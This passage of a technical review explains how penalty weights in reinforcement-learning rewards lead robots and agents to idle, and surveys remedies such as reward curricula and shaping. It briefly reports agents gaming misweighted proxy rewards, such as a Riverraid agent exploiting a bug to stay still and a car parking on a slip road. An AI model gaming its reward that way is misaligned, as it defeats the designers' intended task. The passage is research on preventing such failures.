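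The same project produced a second kind of idling. When the planner recomputed its plan at every policy step, it adapted each plan to wherever the robot was, so a robot that fell behind soon had an easier plan to follow. It could be "lazy" and still collect some reward. Jenelten and colleagues stopped this by normally updating the plan only when a foot landed, about every half second. They call this idling a local optimum too, but their fix changed how the task term worked, so the specification was at least partly at fault.

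In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid in simulation to follow velocity commands over rough terrain. On stepping stones and balance beams, policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. With only the usual reward for matching the commanded velocity, the robot never crossed.

Under their weights, a robot can earn up to 2.0 for matching the commanded speed, 2.0 for matching the commanded turning rate and 1.1 for staying upright. If the command is to walk straight ahead, a halted robot earns the last two in full, which gives it 3.1 out of a possible 5.1 with hardly any penalties. A fall puts all of that reward at risk.

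The speed reward also gives little credit for cautious progress. Its formula is 2·exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the speed error and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as e grows. If the commanded speed were 2σ, for example, a halted robot would earn 0.04 and one moving at 30% of the commanded speed would earn 0.28. A gain of about 0.25 may not be worth the risk of falling.

Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. With this bonus, creeping forward in the example earns about 1.75 more reward than halting. They note that other systems often reward the robot for reaching a position beyond the obstacle, but their robot can't track its own position because it has no odometry.

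The deployed policy crossed the stepping stones in 99.9% of simulated trials. A robot that reliable would earn most of the speed reward while keeping the rewards for turning and balance, so crossing would probably earn more than halting even without the bonus. This suggests that halting is a local optimum, but Chen and colleagues do not settle the question or report the penalties during a crossing. Their ablation study, which removes parts of the system one at a time, does not include a version without the bonus.

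They also had to address stalling in later stages of training. To teach the robot to vault and climb, they added a reward that grew as it approached a point beyond the obstacle, partly to keep it from stalling in front. They then trained it to switch between walking and these skills. A hand-shaped reward for switching failed because any miscalibration made the policy start a skill too early or "refuse to engage at all". They replaced it with rewards for approaching and reaching a target behind the obstacle, and started some episodes on the far side so that the policy would encounter the final reward.

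### Large penalties for violations

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) warn that large penalties for breaking a rule can destabilize training and produce an agent that refuses to move. This risk helps explain why they treat rules as constraints with thresholds. In their benchmark, HazardWorld, agents must collect objects or reach goals while obeying written rules, such as a limit on how often they may step on lava.

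The paper does not support this example with an experiment, so the example is weaker evidence than the other cases. It also leaves open whether refusing to move is an undesirable global optimum or only a local one, which would depend on the size of the penalty.

One of their baselines shows how a low number of violations can be mistaken for caution. It applied random forces to a simulated robot, which hardly moved as a result. Both its violations and its reward were relatively low.

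### Ending the episode early

The clearest case of ending an episode to escape penalties comes from the pendulum task that Hämäläinen and colleagues studied, where the policy could settle on driving the pendulum past the limit. Walker2D's forward fall without a survival bonus may be another example, but Reda and colleagues do not say that the policy fell to escape penalties. Falling forward also produces forward speed, which is rewarded. Checking the rewards just before the fall would help to separate these explanations, because if they were still positive after penalties, the policy had no losses to escape by ending the episode.

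Ljungström's fix in the prosthetics contest created an incentive to fall, at least in theory. Standing still for a full episode with a target speed of 1.25 m/s would lose 2,000 points, and falling early would lose far fewer. Ljungström does not mention deliberate falls. Walking at the target speed still earned 10 points per step, which may have been enough to prevent them.

Designers have a good reason to end an episode after a fall. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, gives the example of a robot that walks perfectly for ten seconds, falls, and then thrashes on the ground. Ending the episode at the fall keeps the energy penalties for thrashing from counting against the good steps that came before.

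Chen and colleagues reduce the incentive to end episodes early in some situations. If their robot leaves its patch of terrain or moves a joint too fast, the episode ends, but the algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, so expected losses still count. If the robot tips over, the episode ends with a probability of only 1% per step. This gives the robot about 100 steps on average to recover, during which it may keep incurring penalties, unless its torso hits something and ends the episode sooner.

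### How often it happens

These cases show that the failure occurs, but not how often. Ljungström, Jenelten and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues mention idling mainly to explain a change to their training, and none gives the share of runs that ended that way. The survival-bonus experiment tested several values of one reward term and found which led to standing still, but it used only one algorithm and one body. Other teams may have seen a robot stand still, lowered a weight and never written about it, and teams whose robots did not idle had no reason to mention it.

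Researchers tend to share examples of unexpected behaviour informally and, as Dharna and colleagues note, seldom document them. Their collection is unlikely to include many agents that stay still to satisfy a constraint, because it was compiled from surprising behaviour and staying still is not very surprising. None of the six cases in its section on exploited reward and score functions involves an agent that idles to avoid a penalty. The closest is a Pokémon-playing agent that lingered in its starting town because animated water and flowers kept triggering a bonus for seeing new things.

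Counting idle robots would be fairly easy. In one set of simulations, Jenelten and colleagues classed a robot as successful if it reached the edge of its terrain patch, failed if its torso touched the ground there, and stuck otherwise. Raising the planner's update rate from 1 to 50 times per second reduced failures by 7.11% and increased successes by 4.25%. If those are percentage points, the stuck share rose by nearly 3 points, so part of the drop in failures came from robots that stayed upright but didn't reach the edge. However, a robot can also get stuck because its leg is caught in a gap, and these simulations tested a policy that was already trained. Making the same count during training, and recording how far each robot moved, would give a first estimate of how often training produces a policy that does nothing.

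## Why weights are hard to set by hand

When a robot stands still, the obvious response is to lower the penalty's weight and train again. The right weight is hard to choose because its effect depends on the size of the term it multiplies, which differs between robots and changes during training.

### Units and scale

Suppose a designer sets the effort penalty at 0.1 times the sum of the absolute motor commands. With every motor at half command, an arm with seven motors loses 0.35 per step and a humanoid with 28 motors loses 1.4, so copying the weight from the arm to the humanoid quadruples the penalty.

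The balance between penalties and rewards also depends on timing. For the same motion, a controller that sends 100 commands per second incurs twice as many per-step penalties as one that sends 50, while a one-off bonus for finishing the task stays the same. A robot that takes twice as long to reach its goal also incurs about twice the penalties for the same bonus.

The balance also shifts as the robot learns. Random commands produce a lot of jerk, so the jerk penalty is large at first and shrinks once the motion becomes smooth. Dividing each term by its typical size doesn't solve this, because that size is very different for a flailing arm and a nearly still one. The collision weights in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* have the same problem, since their effect depends on how well the car already drives.

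Some terms have no common unit. Knox and colleagues give the example of breaking a traffic law, which can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison. They suggest converting everything to money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Converting to money seems less useful for effort penalties, because the electricity a robot arm uses to move a cube is probably worth so little that a penalty set at its market price would hardly affect training.

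Terms also overlap. Penalties for effort, jerk and abrupt commands all shrink when an arm slows down, so three modest weights can add up to a strong incentive to keep still. Halving one of them may then change very little, and adding a fourth penalty can mean that weights that used to work no longer do.

Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task in which a craft must land between two flags, has eight reward terms. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) chose it for a study of weight tuning partly because its default weights differ so much in scale that equal weights don't work.

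### The cost of each trial

A designer usually finds out how a set of weights affects a policy's behavior by training a policy with it. Trying every combination of five values for each of three weights takes 125 training runs, or 375 with three random seeds per combination.

Automating reward design removes some of the human work, but testing each reward still requires training a policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions, trains policies on them and uses the results to revise the functions. In one round, the model wrote eight rewards for a simulated arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the system's initial checks, and each then needed a million steps of training. The resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of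 these rewards are weighted sums and the later revisions mainly adjusted the weights.

The score used to choose between weights can also be wrong. On the walking and crawling tasks of one humanoid benchmark, researchers wrote two simple scripts that scored about as well as the better of the trained policies. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Someone tuning weights to raise that score could end up with a robot that stays in place.

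### When no weight gives the wanted behaviour

Even unlimited training runs might not help a designer find a good weight, because a sensible policy may not score best at any weight. Suppose a designer scores a robot's three possible policies by task − λ·cost, where λ is the penalty weight.

| Policy | Task | Cost | Score at λ = 1 | λ = 1.9 | λ = 2.1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
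| Careful | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.17 | −0.23 | −0.50 |
| Fast | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

Fast scores highest when λ is below 2, its break-even weight, and idle scores highest above 2. Careful never scores highest, because it scores less than fast at any λ below 3 and less than idle at any λ above 4/3.

A designer who thinks the fast robot wears out its motors might raise the weight λ from 1.9 to 2.1, expecting the robot to slow down a little, but it stops instead. Lowering λ again brings back the full speed and wear, and no value in between makes the robot work carefully.

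All three policies are on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one measure without doing worse on another. If cost is on the horizontal axis and task reward on the vertical axis, policies with equal scores lie on a straight line of slope λ, and the highest-scoring policy is on the highest such line. At a cost of 0.3, the line from idle to fast passes through a task reward of 0.6. Careful has a task reward of only 0.4 at that cost, so it lies below the line and no value of λ gives it the highest score.

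If careful earned 0.7 for the same cost, the front would bulge outwards and careful would score highest for λ between 1.5 and about 2.3. *Scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning* gives the general rule that a weighted sum finds only policies on the convex parts of the front, which makes it a poor choice if the designer doesn't know the front's shape. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé add that every policy on the convex hull, the outer edge without the dents, is optimal for some set of weights, but the designer still has to find those weights.

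This conclusion changes if the robot can choose its policy at random at the start of each episode. It can use the fast policy in 60% of episodes and the idle policy in the other 40%, which averages 0.6 on the task at a constraint cost of 0.3. The careful policy scores only 0.4 at the same cost, so it is no longer on the Pareto front when policies are judged by their averages, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

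The 60/40 mixture works in only 60% of episodes. The designer wants some work done in every episode, and neither average measures that. A limit of 0.3 on the average cost wouldn't express this preference either, because the mixture meets the limit and does more of the task than careful. The weighted sum can't single out careful, and it can't single out the mixture either, because at λ = 2 idle, fast and every mixture of them tie at zero.

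*Scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning* proposes the Chebyshev function instead, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is a task reward of 1.0 at no cost, and cost has a weight of 2, idle falls short by 1.0 on the task, fast by 1.0 on cost, and careful by at most 0.6, so careful wins. It wins for any cost weight between 1.2 and about 3.3. The drawback is that this score depends on an episode's totals, whereas standard algorithms maximise a sum of rewards collected step by step. The designer must also still choose a weight, although the range that works is fairly wide in this example.

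### Wrong weights and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) report the best-known experiments on wrongly weighted rewards. They trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Four of the nine were cases of "misweighting", where the proxy has the same terms as the true reward but weights them differently. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in too few places.

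Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. Only one of the five involved a misweighted reward, which penalized lane changes too lightly in a traffic task. The true reward did not fall as the networks grew when the penalty was too light on acceleration, on the health cost of COVID or on jerky movement in Riverraid.

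That tally understates the problem in Riverraid. When Pan and colleagues varied the length of training instead of the network size, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the agent kept optimising the misweighted proxy. A weight that looks fine after a short trial run can therefore fail in a longer one.

All four misweightings made a penalty or a cost too light, whereas a robot usually idles because one is too heavy. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often overweighting produces idleness. Two of the other proxies did lead to behavior similar to idleness. With average speed as the proxy for short commutes, large networks learned to stop their own car on a slip road so that it never slowed the highway traffic. Some Riverraid agents, rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, exploited a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level.

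Later researchers used the same settings to test remedies. *Correlated Proxies* penalizes a policy for visiting situations that a trusted base policy rarely visits. In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands). Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57.38, while training with the best version of the penalty raised it to −1.15. If the base policy already drives, parking forever puts the car in situations that the base policy rarely visits, so it is penalized. But the strength of this penalty is one more weight to set. The published results use the strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer often cannot measure true reward.

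Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward that is still correlated with the proxy to an assumed degree. One variant closely matches the problem of setting weights by hand, since it assumes that the reward terms are known but the right weights are not, and trains the policy against the least favourable weights. This variant performed best under those weights, but its advantage shrank when the test reward included a term missing from training. Liu and colleagues also warn that allowing for too wide a range of rewards can make a policy overly cautious, and for a robot that could mean idling.

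Another remedy is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that optimising an imperfect proxy often improves the true objective only up to a critical point, and proposes a way to stop before reaching it. This could help with the misweighted Riverraid reward. It is unlikely to help an arm that learns to stay still before learning anything about the cube, because no early policy is good enough to keep.

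### How experts choose rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with experience or training in the field design a reward function. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

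The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

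Rewarding only steps without hunger would have been enough, since every available algorithm could learn from that reward. Even so, 97% of participants also rewarded or penalized other states. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 53% submitted one whose optimal policy failed the task in at least some grid layouts.

One participant assigned a reward of −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though each value looks reasonable by itself. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller grid, and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty. It earns 2.7 on the way and about 10 while eating, then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The trip averages roughly 0.13 per step, while an agent that never leaves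 the water earns 0.3 on most steps.

The participant had ranked the four states by how good they were, as 83% of the group did. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. It is easy to make the same mistake when setting the weights in a robot's reward, because a penalty that looks small beside the bonus for finishing may add up to a large one over several hundred steps.

Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had rejected a reward that, under at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted.

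A larger computer experiment supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a simple learning algorithm did the task with each, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scores covered all of training, so they partly reflect how fast the agent learned as well as its final performance. The experiment also used only one grid world, and robot rewards may transfer better. Still, a designer who borrows weights from a published paper would be wise to use its discount factor and algorithm too.

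### Checking weights before training

Designers can find some mistakes in a reward function without training a policy. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for reward functions, covering faults such as missing terms, terms that count the same harm twice, and rewards that rank outcomes differently from people. One of these checks is the comparison of a crash with a parked car, which seven of nine published driving rewards failed.

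Another asks how many crashes a reward tolerates. If p is the success rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same, and failed trips crash halfway, then the car covers this distance per crash at the point of indifference:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

In the earlier driving example, p is 90%. On a 10 km trip, this means one crash per 95 km, so the reward favours driving over parking for any car that crashes less often than that. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards favours driving up to a crash rate about 2,000 times a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

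A crash penalty can be calculated from the crash rate people will accept. To require a million kilometres per crash on 10 km trips, the penalty must be about a million if the reward for a successful trip is 10. But a policy that already succeeds on 99.9% of its trips and crashes on the rest would then average about −990 per trip, so it would do better to stay parked. A penalty that matches the safety people want from a fully trained car is therefore almost useless early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the collision weight from a low value as the car improves.

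A designer can make a similar check for a robot arm without training anything, by comparing the estimated total reward for a competent run with the idle policy's.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of behaviours, and the score measures how closely the reward's totals match those rankings. Ignoring ties, it is (P − Q)/(P + Q), where P is the number of pairs ranked the same way and Q the number ranked the opposite way. In their driving example, success earns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, so a car that crashes on 10% of trips and succeeds on the rest averages 4 and ranks above a parked one. Someone who disagrees with the reward on only that pair out of the six possible pairs would give it a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

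The Lunar Lander study tested whether the coefficient helps people set weights. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights while looking at pairs of landings that an expert had ranked. All of them saw the total reward for each landing, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which suggests that one of the five reward functions worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did.

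Setting the weights remained laborious, as participants adjusted them 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The group was also very small. A perfect score shows only that the reward ranks the chosen examples correctly, and a policy trained on that reward can still get stuck idling.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can add one kind of reward without having to balance it against the others. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, start from a potential Φ, a number attached to each state, and add this to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

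γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the cube task, Φ could be minus the distance from the gripper to the cube, so the arm gains reward as it gets closer and loses that reward if it backs away.

Over an episode, these additions almost entirely cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. Over an unlimited episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the arm started. This adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies does not change.

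Suppose the arm starts 3 units from the cube and γ is 0.99. If it moves one unit closer on each step, it collects about 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98 after discounting, or 3 in total. If it never moves, it collects 0.03 on every step, which also adds up to 3 after discounting. The arm that moves gets its extra reward sooner, which helps it learn that it is going the right way. In an episode with a time limit, the last potential doesn't cancel, so the designer has to set it to zero to keep the guarantee.

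Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another explanation for why the best policy stays the same. For several common algorithms, adding a potential-based shaping reward has the same effect as changing the initial estimates of Q, which leaves the problem itself unchanged.

An energy penalty cannot be written as a potential-based reward. If an arm swings out and returns to exactly where it started, the undiscounted potential rewards sum to zero, but the energy penalties for its commands still add up. The total penalty depends on how the arm moves, and it is zero if the arm stays idle. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that, without more knowledge of the task, a designer cannot guarantee that an added reward that isn't potential-based will leave the best policy unchanged.

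An energy penalty is meant to change how policies rank, because the designer wants a gentle policy to outrank a wasteful one, and so it needs a weight. Guidance towards the cube does not need to change the ranking, so it could take the potential-based form, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robot learning has used simpler shaping rewards without this guarantee. Potential-based guidance may help an arm that is stuck at idle reach the cube, but if the penalty is so heavy that idling is the best policy, idling will still be the best policy after the guidance is added.

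## Learning the task first and adding penalties later

The break-even weight rises with skill, so a penalty that stops an untrained arm from learning may do little harm to a trained one. One remedy is to keep the penalty's weight low until the arm has learned the task. A schedule like this, which trains on some reward terms first and adds the others later, is called a reward curriculum.

### Early versions

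*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used such a schedule to train the four-legged robot ANYmal in simulation. Locomotion policies of this kind move unnaturally when penalties on joint torque and speed are low, but settle into the local optimum of standing still when the penalties are high.

Hwangbo and colleagues kept the cost of missing the commanded velocity at full strength throughout. They multiplied every other cost by a factor k, which starts at 0.3 and grows at each training iteration j:

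k_{j+1} = (k_j)^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 moves it slightly closer to 1. The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000.

The penalties therefore start at 30% of their final strength rather than at zero. The starting value must still be low enough that the robot doesn't just stand still, and Hwangbo and colleagues suggest tuning it by watching the first hundred iterations. This adds another number to set by hand, but a bad choice shows up quickly.

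The policies worked on the real robot. One followed random velocity commands with an average error of 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best existing controller, and used about 30% less torque. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to walk first and to save effort afterwards. The comparisons don't isolate the curriculum's effect, because the comparison policies were trained with different simulated motors but the same training procedure.

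A fixed schedule raises the penalties whether or not the robot has learned anything. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control in High-Dexterity Assembly Tasks* (2022), Leyendecker, Schmitz and colleagues instead raised the weights as the robot's success improved. According to Freitag and colleagues, the reason was that training on the full reward led to local optima and was very sensitive to individual weights.

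### The two-stage curriculum

Freitag and colleagues published a two-stage version in 2024 and revised it in 2026. The revised version uses the reward (1 − w)·r_task + w·r_aux and starts with w = 0, so the agent is not penalized for wasting energy while it learns the task. The program still measures the auxiliary term at every step and stores it in the replay buffer with the state, the action, the next state and the task reward, keeping the two reward terms separate.

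The second stage begins when the task reward stops improving. To detect this, the program averages the task reward over the last 1,000 steps, smooths the resulting curve and fits a straight line to its recent history. The fit is a Huber regression, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few lucky episodes don't tilt the line much. If β is the slope of the line and r̄ the average task reward, the switch requires both of these:

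β < 0.001 for 10 readings in a row

r̄ > 1.5 × r̄_random

Here r̄_random is the reward a random policy earned during the first 10,000 steps. Without the second condition, an agent that hadn't started learning would look the same as one that had finished. The condition is rather weak when rewards are sparse, because a random policy earns almost nothing and a few accidental successes are enough to satisfy it.

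After the switch, the weight rises gradually to its target. For a linear rise over T steps, the formula is:

w = w_target × min(1, (t − t_switch)/T)

The main experiments used T = 200,000. If an agent with a target weight of 0.5 switches at step 600,000, its weight is 0.25 at step 700,000 and stays at 0.5 from step 800,000 onwards.

The stored steps remain useful because the program recalculates their rewards with the current weight, w. For example, a step that earned 0.6 on the task term and −0.8 on the auxiliary term has a reward of 0.6 in the first stage, 0.25 when w reaches 0.25, and −0.10 when w reaches 0.5. The critic can therefore learn which actions are wasteful from steps that the agent took before waste was penalized. This works for off-policy algorithms such as TD3 and SAC. PPO could use the schedule but could not reuse the stored steps in this way.

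The 2024 version applied the full penalty at once, after the critic's estimate of the return had stayed above a threshold for some time. That threshold was 50 for the control tasks, but for a mobile robot it was 6 with TD3 and 20 with SAC. The plateau rule avoids this tuning, and Freitag and colleagues used the same settings for it in every 2026 experiment.

A threshold can also fail to trigger. In one 2026 comparison, neither the old rule nor a rule requiring an average task reward of 0.5 ever triggered on a swimming task, so the agent never faced a penalty.

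The designer still has to decide which terms belong in the first stage. Freitag and colleagues took the mobile robot's terms for speed, smooth driving and staying near the path and added them to the first stage one at a time. Each addition made the robot reach its goal less often than training on the task terms alone did.

### Results in 2026

Freitag and colleagues tested the revised method on 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, four ManiSkill3 arm tasks and a simulated mobile robot. They trained TD3 and SAC with and without the curriculum, using three random seeds for each setting. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so the curriculum version spent fewer steps on the full reward.

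The table gives averages over both algorithms. For the mobile robot, it also averages over weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| Test | Weight | Measure | Full reward throughout | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3 | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| ManiSkill3 | 0.25 | Total reward | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Mobile robot | 0.25 to 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Control Suite | 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
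| Control Suite | 0.5 | Total reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |

The gains in total reward best explain the failure. Any method that puts more weight on the task should raise the task reward, but higher totals show that ordinary training was missing policies that scored better under the reward as written.

The benefit of the curriculum depends on the weight. On the arm tasks, a weight of 0.25 badly hurt ordinary SAC and TD3, while the curriculum kept success near 100%. At 0.5, the curriculum versions also lost some success but stayed clearly ahead. At 0.75, every method ended near 0% success.

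Penalties count nine times as much relative to the task term at a weight of 0.75 as at 0.25. An arm that learns the task and then stops doing it under the full reward may have stopped because idling had become the best policy. If so, the reward has a bad optimum at that weight, and no training order can fix it. The result doesn't prove this, because the second stage could also have lost a policy that still earned more reward than idling.

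### A missing constant and an idle finger

The Control Suite figures don't match the formula in the appendix, which gives the action term as minus the sum of the command sizes. That term can never be positive, so with a task reward of 0.419 and a weight of 0.5, the total could be at most 0.21, but the reported average is 0.637. The experiments must have used an action term shifted upwards to be positive.

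The formula of one minus the average command size fits the results well. Under it, a policy that sends no commands and earns nothing on the task scores 0.5 in total instead of zero. Adding this constant doesn't change which policy is best, because every episode in the suite has the same length.

The action term helps identify idle policies. TD3's exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average size of about 0.08, so if the policy itself outputs zero, the action term is 0.92 and the total is 0.46.

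TD3 scored exactly that without the curriculum on finger-spin, a task where a simulated finger must keep a hinged object spinning. Its score in the 2024 experiments, which used an unshifted penalty on the average command size, also fits: −80 over 1,000 steps, or −0.08 per step. Both scores suggest that only the noise was moving the finger.

This table gives the total reward for finger-spin and some other tasks. The weight is 0.25 for PullCube, an arm task, and 0.5 for the rest.

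| Task | TD3 | TD3, task first | SAC | SAC, task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger-spin | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Walker-run | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Fish-swim | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Finger-turn-easy | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| PullCube | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

On finger-spin, idling was clearly a local optimum, since both curriculum versions scored far higher under the same final reward.

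The curriculum worked less well on cheetah-run, where SAC improved to 0.62 but TD3 scored 0.46 with or without it. TD3 seems to have reached the second stage and then become idle, even though SAC's result shows that running could score more. A policy still in the first stage would have had no reason to keep its commands small.

The curriculum lowered the total reward on the last two tasks in the table with both algorithms, and on fish-swim with TD3. These drops probably have different causes:

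- Fish-swim with TD3 ended at 0.38, below the 0.46 for sending no commands. The fish would have scored more by doing nothing, so idling may be a bad optimum here, or at least one that neither method could clearly beat. But the standard deviation across three runs was 0.22, so the drop may come from a single poor run.
- On PullCube, the curriculum did at least as well on the task itself, so its lower total must come from the penalties. Ordinary training had found a policy with a better balance. Learning the task first can evidently leave an agent in a local optimum of its own, where it works harder than the reward justifies.
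- Finger-turn-easy is the one task on which the curriculum also did worse at the task. Ordinary training had already learned something useful there, so there was little for the curriculum to fix.

Freitag and colleagues found that total reward decreased mainly on tasks where the task reward was low and the agent collected auxiliary reward without learning the task. This description fits fish-swim better than PullCube. On a task like fish-swim, a designer should run the bad-optimum test before giving the curriculum more training time.

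Across the suite, agents trained with the curriculum performed better on the tasks but used more effort. If the action term is one minus the average command size, commands averaged about 0.15 without the curriculum and 0.21 with it.

### Timing and resets

The exact timing of the switch seems to matter little, provided the first stage is long enough. In 2026 experiments on five tasks, switching at 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps did about as well as the plateau rule. Switching at 250,000 steps did worse but still clearly beat training on the full reward from the start. The speed of the change mattered even less, as raising the weight over 200,000 steps was only slightly better than raising it at once.

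In 2024, agents often learned quickly enough to switch much earlier. On an easy reaching task, they switched after roughly 100,000 of the 2,000,000 training steps. On a harder task, turning an object with a finger, they switched after about 1,200,000 steps or not at all.

Freitag and colleagues also tested what the agent carries from one stage to the next. At the switch, they either reset the neural networks to random values or emptied the replay buffer. If the networks hold most of the useful information, resetting them should hurt performance more than emptying the buffer.

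In 2024, researchers tested TD3 on finger-spin, walker-run and a task in which a cart swings up a pole. Resetting the networks did lasting harm, while emptying the replay buffer made little difference. The researchers concluded that the main benefit came from networks already trained on the task.

The effects were milder in the 2026 results, which came from SAC trained on finger-spin and on pulling a cube with a tool, with two seeds. Resetting the networks disrupted training right after the switch, but performance soon recovered to a similar final level. Emptying the buffer made rewards more variable but also had little effect on final performance.

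The gradual rise in the weight may explain the difference. In 2024, the full penalty applied as soon as the network was reset, so the agent was in nearly the same position as one without a curriculum. In 2026, the penalty stayed below full strength for 200,000 steps after the reset, and the agent could relearn from a buffer full of successful episodes. Freitag and colleagues say that emptying the buffer did so little harm because the weight rises just as slowly afterwards, which lets the agent refill the buffer with successful steps. The two experiments also used different algorithms, and two seeds are too few to settle the question.

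### Losing the task in the second stage

An agent can learn the task in the first stage and stop doing it in the second, when the penalties are added. Freitag and colleagues listed this as a limitation in 2024, and their results for the cart and pole include an example. SAC with the curriculum scored 725 when trained with a penalty weight w_c of 0.5, and −79 when trained with a weight of 1. They calculated both scores with a weight of 1, so the policy trained with the lighter penalty was also far better under the heavier one. The agent trained with the heavier penalty apparently ended up idle, even though idling was not the best policy at that weight.

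As a precaution that takes little extra work, a designer who wants a heavy penalty could save the policy at an intermediate weight and score it under the final reward. If training at the final weight produces a policy that scores worse, the saved policy is the better choice. Changing the weight more slowly, as in the 2026 experiments, might also help, but those experiments did not include this task.

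All of these curriculum results come from simulation, with three or four seeds in most comparisons. Real hardware adds a problem because nothing restrains the robot during the first stage. Freitag and colleagues didn't compare their method with constrained algorithms, so it is unclear whether one with a sensible limit would have learned the same tasks as well.

### A truck that slowed down

*Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2024) found almost no benefit from a reward curriculum. Chehreghani also co-wrote both two-stage papers. The simulated truck had to cover 2,200 metres of highway among 15 cars within 500 seconds. A policy trained with PPO set the truck's speed, following distance and lane once a second.

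The reward, in euros, deducted the driver's wages, the cost of electricity, and €1,000 for a collision, a near-collision or leaving the road, and added €2.78 for arriving. The first of the curriculum's three stages included the wages and the €1,000 penalties, the second added the electricity cost, and the third added the payment for arriving.

Pathare and colleagues ran the experiment with the plain costs, and again with wages and electricity divided by the distance covered in each step. The table shows how often the truck arrived, averaged over five trained models.

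| Costs | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | No curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44.80% | 10.35% | 7.15% | 2.50% |
| Divided by distance | 57.45% | 49.15% | 73.50% | 73.25% |

With plain costs, adding the price of electricity cut the truck's average speed from 11.4 to 3.8 m/s, even though driving slowly costs more overall. A steady trip at 22 m/s costs about €2.32 in wages and electricity, while parking for the full 500 seconds costs €6.94 in wages.

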